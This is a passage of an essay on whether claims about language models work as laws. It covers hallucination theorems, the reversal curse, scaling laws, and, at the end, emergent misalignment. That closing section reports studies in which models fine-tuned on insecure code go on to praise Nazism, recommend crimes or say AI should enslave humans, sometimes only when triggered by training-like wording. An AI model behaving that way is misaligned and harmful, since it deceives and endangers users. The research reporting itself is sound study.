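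The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that could appear in the documents the training data come from. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 theorem lets researchers choose which outputs count as errors, but they must do so before the error rate means anything.

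### Whether theorems are laws of behaviour

A critic could object that these results are mathematics, not laws about how language models behave. They would be true even if nobody had built a language model, and no experiment could refute them. If a model with 262,144 bits of memory seemed to copy 20,000 random tokens reliably, engineers would look for extra memory rather than doubt the proof.

Mathematics can rule out observable events, even though the critic is right about the theorems themselves. Leonhard Euler proved that no walk through the city of Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. His proof concerned abstract networks, but it meant that everyone who tried the walk would fail, however they chose their route. That the bridges were arranged as Euler described was an empirical fact, and building another bridge could have made the walk possible.

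A claim about a language model combines a theorem with the empirical statement that the model meets the theorem's conditions. A test could show that the prediction "This model retains only 262,144 bits and so will not reliably copy 20,000 random tokens" is false. The prediction also isn't trivial in the way that "corkscrews remove corks" is, because nobody could work out the limit of 16,793 tokens just from knowing what "memory" means. In Woodward's terms, the limit is invariant under any change to the weights or training data that doesn't change the size of the memory.

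Researchers can learn more about actual models from a theorem whose conditions are easy to check. For a fixed memory, they only have to count the bits and make sure that the model has no other access to the text. They can estimate δ for a base model by comparing how often training samples and generated samples exceed the threshold, but they also need to know which statements are errors. The TC⁰ results are harder to apply because they describe a model that accepts inputs of unlimited length, and no real model does. If a transformer loses track of the balls after 200 swaps, researchers still have to examine its layers and training to learn why it failed at that length.

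## The reversal curse: facts learned in one order only

Unlike the theorems about copying and state tracking, which hold whatever text a model has trained on, the reversal curse is a claim about what models learn from particular text. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?", but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Researchers have since found exceptions by changing the training text, the training objective, the order in which a model fills in words, and whether it reasons before answering.

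### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, which let them control the order of each fact. One group of 30 facts always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept its order. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible.

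When a question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7 percent of the time for description-first facts and 50.0 percent for name-first facts. When the question reversed the order, the figures were 0.1 and 0.0 percent. For name-first facts, the researchers also compared the probability of the right name after the description with that of a random name from the same data, and could not detect a difference. A smaller GPT-3 model and a Llama-1 model failed in the same way, and a larger dataset did not help.

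They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because outside researchers do not know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data.

The claim covers only facts that a model learned in training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 easily infers "B is A". In a footnote, Berglund and colleagues also limited the claim to *autoregressive* transformers, which generate text from left to right. They left open whether other language models have the same problem.

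### Why training in one order may not help with the other

In next-token training, a model reads "Daphne Barrington is" and adjusts its weights to make the description more probable. It gets no practice at producing the name from the description, because the description comes later. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that probability theory connects the two orders:

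> P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

If a model's probabilities always obeyed this equation, learning one order would also teach it the other. But a network computes P(A | B) from whatever weights are active when it reads B, not from the equation. Training on "A is B" need not change those weights in a useful way.

A simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose its weights form a table Y, in which the entry Y(B, A) measures how strongly the input A supports the output B. Training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A), but the answer to the reversed question depends on Y(A, B), a separate entry. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer. The forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability never exceeds that of a random guess, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theoretical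 Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, including weights that start at zero.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, in which the correct name scores exactly the same as every other name in its group. This matches Berglund and colleagues' comparison with random names, although the proof does not cover GPT-3, which has many layers.

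### Changing the training text

Adding "B is A" to the training text can remove the failure, but this is not an exception to the claim, because the model has then seen both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) automate this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. Keeping names intact is essential. When Kitouni and colleagues reversed every token, which turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", backward recall stayed at zero.

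Ma and colleagues found a more surprising remedy. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with one billion parameters on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", without their reversals. They also added *identity* sentences, which link people only to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The model then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when trained on the forward facts alone. This counts as an exception because the model is an ordinary autoregressive transformer and the added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

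Ma and colleagues also proved that identity sentences let a one-layer transformer answer reversed questions. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, tends towards a table of weights that is simple in a certain mathematical sense. The simplest table that links Alice to Alice, Bob to Bob and Alice to Bob also links Bob to Alice. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which it might have learned in pretraining.

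### Changing the objective

A *masked* objective hides some tokens in a text and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. If the name A is hidden in "A is B", the model is trained to predict A from B, although the text has only one order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model whose training objective differs from Llama's, reached about 80 percent on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0. Fine-tuning Llama with a new method that lets attention run in both directions raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

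Kitouni and colleagues found that hiding a fixed share of the tokens worked badly in both directions, partly because a long name may never be completely hidden. Choosing the share at random, from none of the tokens to all of them, worked better. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for this objective and for next-token training.

| Facts | Next-token, forward | Next-token, backward | Random masking, forward | Random masking, backward |
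|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pairs of symbols | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia articles | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The models also differed in architecture, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results with one architecture for every objective. The advantage of random masking is much smaller on real text. Models trained on next-token prediction also score above zero there, perhaps because the articles state some facts in both orders.

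Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which predictions are responsible for the improvement. Their training data included many facts in both orders, but the test facts appeared in only one. Next-token training still gave close to zero accuracy on the reversed questions. A masked model, BERT-Large, scored 86.4 percent on facts about fictional celebrities. When the researchers never hid A in training, accuracy fell to 0 percent, as it did in two other datasets.

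They obtained a similar result with Gemma-3-4B, a left-to-right model. They trained it on texts that gave a sentence with blanks and then in full, for example "[blank] is B" followed by "A is B". Its accuracy on the celebrity facts was 45.0 percent, but 0 percent when the training texts never blanked out A. The architecture did not have to change, because B appeared before the model had to predict A. Ordinary next-token training therefore covered the reversed prediction, and the new objective amounted to a change in the order of the text.

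When A was never blank, Gemma could still copy it from the first version of the sentence. Practice at repeating a name was not enough, although Ma and colleagues' identity sentences consist almost entirely of such repetition. The two studies used different models and data, and neither explains why their results differ.

### Diffusion language models

A *masked diffusion* language model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Such models help show whether the curse is due to left-to-right prediction. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a test of one, LLaDA, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA produced the next line 48.8 percent of the time and the previous line 42.4 percent of the time. The figures for GPT-4o were 82.7 and 34.3 percent. LLaDA's gap is much smaller mostly because it scored lower in the forward direction,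 but it also did better than GPT-4o in reverse.

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffER* that LLaDA still has the reversal curse. They trained it on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer the question "A's parent is whom?" The table gives its accuracy on four other questions.

| Question | Given | Answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | A | B | 92.00 |
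| Whose child is A? | A | B | 24.45 |
| Whose parent is B? | B | A | 24.92 |
| Who is B's child? | B | A | 46.73 |

The first two questions go from A to B, as in training, but accuracy on the second is as low as on the third. Much of the loss therefore comes from the change of wording rather than direction. Even the lower figures are far above the near-zero accuracy of Berglund and colleagues' models. The question-and-answer training also went in only one direction, because it hid only the answer, B.

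Jeon and colleagues point out that a masked objective does not fully explain LLaDA's success. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to predict A from a B that comes *after* the gap, but in a reversed question B comes *before* the gap. They explain the transfer with a one-layer model, in which B contributes the following amount to the score for A:

> α × Y(A, B)

Here α is the attention weight on B, and Y is a table of the kind described earlier. With the usual ways of encoding position, the position of B affects α but not Y. Training with A hidden raises Y(A, B). The reversed question uses the same entry, so the training also helps the model answer it, as long as α is large enough.

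To test this account, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. On ten-token texts, the diffusion model was 99.3 percent accurate in the trained order and 43.1 percent in reverse, compared with 99.8 and 0 percent for an autoregressive model. They then changed only how the diffusion model encoded position. A method that mixes position into the stored information reduced reverse accuracy to 11.5 percent, while one that only adjusts attention according to distance raised it to 99.8 percent. Forward accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

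This is strong evidence that the mechanism affects the errors, because the researchers altered one part of the design and reverse accuracy changed as their theory predicted. Full-size LLaDA showed a similar but weaker effect. When they fine-tuned it on facts in one order, the correct answers to reversed questions became steadily more probable, though less so than the answers in the trained order.

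### Whether both orders share one memory

A model that answers in both directions might store each fact once and read it either way. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models they had trained with masked text. They found that the activations just before the model completed a fact were far from those just before it completed the reverse. They also trained a probe to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish this difference from the one between two unrelated facts. In BERT, the probe mostly confused this difference with the one between two facts about the same person.

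Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two orders as separate entries. The evidence only suggests this. One activation leads to the answer B and the other to A, so the activations might differ even if the model stored the fact only once.

Separate entries would fit Jeon and colleagues' account, because Y(B, A) and Y(A, B) are different numbers in diffusion models too. Next-token training on "A is B" raises only Y(B, A), whereas masked training raises both. On this view, models with and without the curse store facts in much the same way but were trained on different predictions. We then don't need a different mechanism of the kind in Fodor's account to explain why some models avoid the curse, although the positional encoding helps to explain how well they avoid it.

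Wang and Sun (2025) propose another explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*. A transformer recognises the name "Tom Smith" in its early layers but prepares to output it in its late layers, and may not connect the two representations. Linking representations of the same thing is an example of what cognitive scientists call the *binding problem*.

To remove this difficulty, Wang and Sun represented each person by one learned list of numbers instead of a name. They trained ordinary transformers on both orders of facts about some people and one order of facts about others. The transformers could reverse most of the facts they had seen in only one order. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.975. When each person had a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0 percent.

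So an autoregressive transformer can learn to reverse facts it was trained on in only one order, at least in an artificial setting. Simple names alone are not enough, since Jeon and colleagues' autoregressive model failed even with single letters as names. Unlike Wang and Sun's transformers, that model was not trained on other facts in both orders.

Wang and Sun also built a model that reads names but predicts an internal representation of the next person rather than the tokens of that person's name. It could reverse many facts, but did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared a first or last name. These results support the binding explanation, though Wang and Sun designed the model for this task and had to specify where in the network it should represent people.

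### Reasoning before answering

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question *direct* if its answer came second in the source text and *reverse* if its answer came first. To distinguish failed recall from missing knowledge, they considered only facts that a model could reproduce when given the preceding text. GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9 percent of these facts for direct questions and 74 percent for reverse questions. Reasoning reduced the gap from about nine points to two.

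Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they answered without reasoning. The gap for GPT-5 is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found, but many facts on Wikipedia probably appear in both orders in the training data. These results therefore show how well large commercial models handle reversed questions in practice, but not whether they can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

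Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions but cannot always recall it. A simpler explanation is that the list puts A in the prompt, so the model can go from A to B, as in training. Reasoning might help in the same way if a model writes down possible names and checks each one.

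In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts that need no intermediate steps, but that invented facts in the reasoning make a wrong final answer more likely.

### The narrowest version of the claim

The following version excludes the known exceptions:

> Let A and B be names or descriptions, each several tokens long. Suppose an autoregressive transformer learns by next-token prediction from text that contains no identity sentences about A or B and that puts A before B wherever it connects them. If a prompt then contains B but not A and requires an immediate answer, the model gives A no higher probability than a random alternative of the same kind.

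For full-size models, the claim holds only ceteris paribus, although a similar claim is strict for one-layer transformers that meet the assumptions of the proofs. Identity sentences are on the list of conditions only because Ma and colleagues happened to try them, and the original claim gave no reason to exclude them. Other text that seems irrelevant may have the same effect, so nobody can yet list all the conditions. Some of the evidence that A is no more probable than an alternative also comes from tests on only 30 facts, which could easily miss a small difference.

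## Scaling laws across architectures

Language model researchers usually use "law" to mean a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's *loss* from its size and the amount of its training text. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. At a loss of 1.94, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, since e^−1.94 ≈ 0.14.

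People who cite scaling laws often conflate three claims for which the evidence is quite different: that loss falls as a power law when models and datasets grow, that the exponents are the same in every architecture, and that a model's loss predicts its performance on tasks.

### The Chinchilla formula

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss falls predictably with model size over many orders of magnitude. Their results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers and concluded that size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model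 with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

They summarised their training runs with the formula

> L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the *reducible* loss. Each is a power law, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks its term by the same percentage. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by 21 percent, whether the model starts with one billion or 100 billion.

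With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the formula gives the following loss for Chinchilla:

> 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read the data points off one of the original figures and repeated the fit on 240 runs.

| Constant | 2022 estimate | 2024 estimate (standard error) |
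|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to two decimal places had made the published fit worse still. The original paper also reported very narrow uncertainty intervals, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 runs.

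The new constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the old prediction, but they break it down differently. Under the old constants, limited data added about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size did, while under the new ones the two added about the same amount. The optimal ratio was roughly 70 tokens per parameter under the old formula and is about 20 under the new one, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The predicted losses also differ more at larger scales. For a model 100 times as large with 100 times as much data, the old constants give 1.75 and the new ones 1.85.

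### How well a power law fits

The formula uses the same β for models of every size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla runs separately at each model size and found values of β mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. More flexible curves fitted the runs better than the formula. The estimate also depends on which runs a researcher includes. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), a fit to 217 of the smaller runs gave β = 0.46 or 0.44, depending on the assumptions about errors. Estimates of β from the same set of experiments therefore range from 0.28 to 0.46.

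The constants in a fitted scaling law can compensate for one another. Over a limited range, a steep curve that levels off at a high floor looks much like a shallow curve with a low floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

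In practice, these formulas are mainly used to predict the loss of a large training run from smaller ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) calls the Chinchilla formula "not a great predictive model" for that purpose. There is much better evidence that loss falls smoothly within the range of the runs than there is for any particular exponent.

Some of the best evidence for a regularity comes from whole loss curves rather than final losses. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on computer-generated images or records of chess games. They gave each model close to the best amount of data for its size, subtracted the estimated floor from its loss curve, and rescaled the curve so that training time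 and reducible loss both ended at 1. The curves for all sizes then fell on top of one another. When the learning rate decreased towards the end of training, the remaining differences between sizes were smaller than those between runs with different random seeds.

A sum of power laws would produce this collapse. In suitable units, let the reducible loss be t^−μ + p^−ν for a model with p parameters after t tokens. At the best training length for a given amount of compute, the data term is r = ν/μ times the size term. After a fraction x of the training, the rescaled loss is

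> (r x^−μ p^−ν + p^−ν) / (r p^−ν + p^−ν) = (r x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The size p cancels, so models of every size follow the same curve for a given dataset and learning-rate schedule. Qiu and colleagues compared sizes within one architecture, so their result supports the claim that loss follows power laws but is not evidence that different architectures share exponents.

### Exponents in different architectures

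Suppose two architectures have the same β, but B is 15 percent lower for one of them. That architecture needs about 36 percent fewer tokens to reduce the data term to any given value. If it also had a lower β, its advantage would shrink as the training data grew, and the other architecture would eventually overtake it. A developer who picks an architecture from small experiments therefore relies on the exponents being nearly equal.

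An early large comparison suggested that performance improves with compute at different rates in different architectures. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of ten architectures and fitted a straight line to each architecture's pretraining performance as compute increased. The slope was 0.54 for the standard transformer, 0.32 for a network based on lightweight convolutions, 0.25 for Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, and 0.08 for ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer.

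These slopes are not estimates of α or β, because the straight-line fits include no floor. Every model also trained for the same number of steps with the same type of learning-rate schedule, and the recall experiments showed that a learning rate that suits one architecture may not suit another. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to trust the result for their largest *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel parts, or experts.

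More recent fits have given conflicting results. Merrill and colleagues, in their work on Olmo Hybrid, fitted formulas of the same form to transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models. The formulas accounted for at least 99.8 percent of the variance, and the exponents were statistically indistinguishable, while the coefficients differed. At seven billion parameters, the hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens than a closely matched transformer to reach the same loss.

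In 2025, Ludziejewski and colleagues proposed a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models that has the Chinchilla form for any fixed number of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) explains that both the coefficients and the exponents in this law change with the number of experts. If that is right, scaling exponents differ even within one family of architectures.

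Finding no difference between two architectures' scaling exponents is weak evidence that the exponents are equal, because a small difference barely changes the architectures' relative losses over the range of a typical experiment. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares transformers, Mamba and hybrids at four sizes and five compute budgets spanning a factor of 20. If two architectures' exponents for compute differed by 0.01, the ratio of their reducible losses would change by only 3 percent over that range (20^0.01 ≈ 1.03). Over a millionfold range, it would change by 15 percent.

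Sometimes the exponents are not comparable. *Looped* models pass each token through the same layers several times, so one parameter has the effect of several. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) warns against comparing their exponents with those of ordinary transformers, because the parameter count N means something different in each. It instead compares the lowest loss each architecture can reach for a given amount of compute.

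A weaker generalisation is that architectures share the form of the law but not its constants. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that the learning curves of deep networks followed the same set of laws across architectures and datasets, but with exponents that varied with details such as the training algorithm.

### Loss and performance on tasks

Developers care about loss mainly because they expect a model with a lower loss to be more useful. In the most favourable cases, accuracy on a task is a linear function of a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found this kind of predictable improvement in only 18, or 39 percent. In the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then fell (or the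 reverse), jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The 39 percent is not a fixed property of language models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance went up and down in one research group's models and improved smoothly in another's. The groups used different architectural details, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar to reveal one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with better measurements, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

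The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a web dataset, with models trained on another, RedPajama. Both groups followed the same curve on the task HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss when they measured it on computer code. On another task, CoQA, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

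*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a result that would explain some of these exceptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and even tokeniser, as long as the training data stay the same.

Tay and colleagues' results include exceptions to this version too, since all their models were trained on the same data with the same tokeniser. A standard transformer and a Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, both had a loss of 1.61. After further training on language-understanding tasks, the standard transformer scored 78.3 on the SuperGLUE benchmark and the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0. Another transformer with a loss of 1.75 scored 74.0, while a convolutional network with a loss of 1.76 scored 65.6. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE requires a model to compare separate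 parts of its input, which convolutions are poorly suited to. Fodor's account fits these cases, because we can't explain why two models with equal loss score differently without mentioning how each one processes text. The correspondence may still hold for models that answer without further training.

A lower loss also does not guarantee better performance on every task. After pretraining, Merrill and colleagues' hybrid was better than the matched transformer at mathematics but worse at code, scoring 17.1 to the transformer's 19.6. After a further stage of training, the hybrid was slightly ahead on code.

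### Why the law might survive different mechanisms

Loss is an average over every kind of token, so architectures with similar losses can differ greatly in mechanism. In ordinary text, the transformer's advantage in recall affects only a small share of tokens, but a test of recall depends almost entirely on those tokens. This helps to explain why architectures can have similar losses and different abilities. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for why loss follows a power law, which averaging does not explain.

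The more common explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Text contains a huge number of patterns, such as words, facts and skills, and some are far more common than others. Suppose the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a, where a is greater than 1, and models learn the most common patterns first. A model that has learned K patterns still makes errors on the rest, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to K^−(a−1). With a = 1.5, learning four times as many patterns halves the remaining loss. How a network stores each pattern makes no difference, as long as the number of patterns it can learn grows with its size in the same way.

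On this account, architectures trained on the same text should have similar exponents, and exceptions should appear when the text changes. An architecture that learns patterns in a different order, or cannot learn some of them, could also be an exception.

Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) look for the cause of scaling laws in the network's internal representations. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Doubling the network's width therefore roughly halves the interference, and if interference causes most of the reducible loss, that loss roughly halves too.

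Liu and colleagues tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as the data-based account predicts. With strong superposition, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. But when the data was very uneven, with frequencies falling faster than about 1/k^1.5, the exponent rose above 1 and again depended on the data.

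This is good evidence about the small network, because changing the mechanism changed the exponent. For language models, the evidence is only correlational. In four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the overlaps between the output directions for different tokens were roughly proportional to 1/m, and the loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1. All four families are transformers, so these results do not show that the exponent is the same in other architectures.

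*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) extends the idea to all the main exponents. Liu and Gore argue that loss is also proportional to 1/depth, because layers with similar functions average out one another's errors, and to 1/(training time)^(1/3), because of the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. A transformer's parameter count, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N is roughly proportional to width³, so a loss proportional to 1/width is roughly proportional to 1/N^(1/3). Both α and β should then be about one third, near Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.35 and 0.37.

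Liu and Gore expect architecture and data to alter the coefficients but not the exponents, much as the fluids and magnets Batterman discusses share an exponent despite their different forces. Merrill and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but a mixture-of-experts law with varying exponents does not. The theory allows some exceptions. For example, the depth term would fall as 1/depth³ if successive layers carried out the small steps of one smooth process instead of averaging errors. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

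An experiment that changed only the data could help decide between the two explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on computer code, and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53 respectively. The similarity of these powers does not rule out the data-based account, because the exponents α and β may still have changed. In their formula the power is β/(α + β), which stays the same if α and β both double.

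Data-based theories have not yet predicted the exponents from the data alone either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives them from a constant and the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. The best value of the constant was 1.5 for one dataset and 1.0 for two others when the amount of data varied, but 0.5 for all three when model size varied.

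### What scaling fits hold equal

A fit of the Chinchilla kind holds several things fixed while N and D vary:

- the architecture, and roughly the ratio of width to depth
- the mixture of training text and the tokeniser
- the text on which researchers measure the loss
- the training objective and the optimiser, the method that adjusts the weights
- the number of passes through the data, normally one.

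Even Chinchilla did not quite meet the last condition, since it was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. Small departures from some conditions matter little. For example, Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio of width to depth from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss.

Most of these conditions call for the comparative reading of "other things being equal", since the formula compares models that differ in size or data and are otherwise alike. The learning-rate schedule is an exception, because it has to be *right* for each run rather than the same for all of them. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model does best when the learning rate finishes falling just as training ends, and noticeably worse if the schedule is more than 25 percent longer than the training run. Using a single long schedule made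 short runs look less effective than they were, which contributed to the advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models.

This condition belongs to the exclusive reading, which requires that nothing interferes, and the list of possible interferences is open-ended. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other runs with similar compute, and they could not explain why. If researchers could discard any run that missed the curve, no result would count against the law.

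Qiu and colleagues' collapse is a partial safeguard because it can reveal a badly configured run without relying on a missed prediction of the final loss. When they gave small networks of every width the same learning rate instead of adjusting it to the width, the rescaled curves no longer matched, even at sizes where the final losses were almost identical to those of correctly configured networks. This partly meets Pietroski and Rey's condition that whatever excuses an exception must also explain something else.

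## Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment resembles the psychological laws that Fodor and Kim discussed more closely than scaling laws do, because it connects one kind of training with a broad change in conduct. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour often also behaves badly on questions unrelated to the training examples. Answers are *misaligned* if they conflict with human values. Researchers called the effect *emergent* because it was unexpected and clearest in more capable models.

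### The original experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new programming tasks. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

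The researchers measured the effect by sampling answers to eight open-ended questions. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues compared these models with three control groups. The first was fine-tuned on secure code written for the same requests. The second was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which is known as jailbreak fine-tuning. The third was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. None of the controls became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third control is the most informative because its training data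 differed from the original insecure-code data only in the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the intent the replies appear to show as well as their content.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later reported an exception to the result of the teaching control. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 percent when the questions included wording like that of the training requests, such as a remark about preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the rate with such wording was only 0.3 percent.

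The original result can be stated as a rate with its scope:

> When GPT-4o is fine-tuned on the 6,000 insecure-code examples and then answers the eight questions at temperature 1 with no system prompt, a GPT-4o judge scores about 20 percent of its answers as misaligned.

Other things being equal, narrow fine-tuning on bad replies makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than fine-tuning on good replies does. This comparative claim interests most researchers more than a precise claim that covers only one model and one dataset.

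### Which models show the effect

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that Turner's team found emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40 percent. The rate increased with size except in the Gemma family. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) adds that a 14-billion-parameter model could reach 40 percent while remaining coherent 99 percent of the time.

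In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 14 billion to 32 billion parameters, including the newer Gemma 3, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 models are hybrids, so emergent misalignment is not limited to pure transformers.

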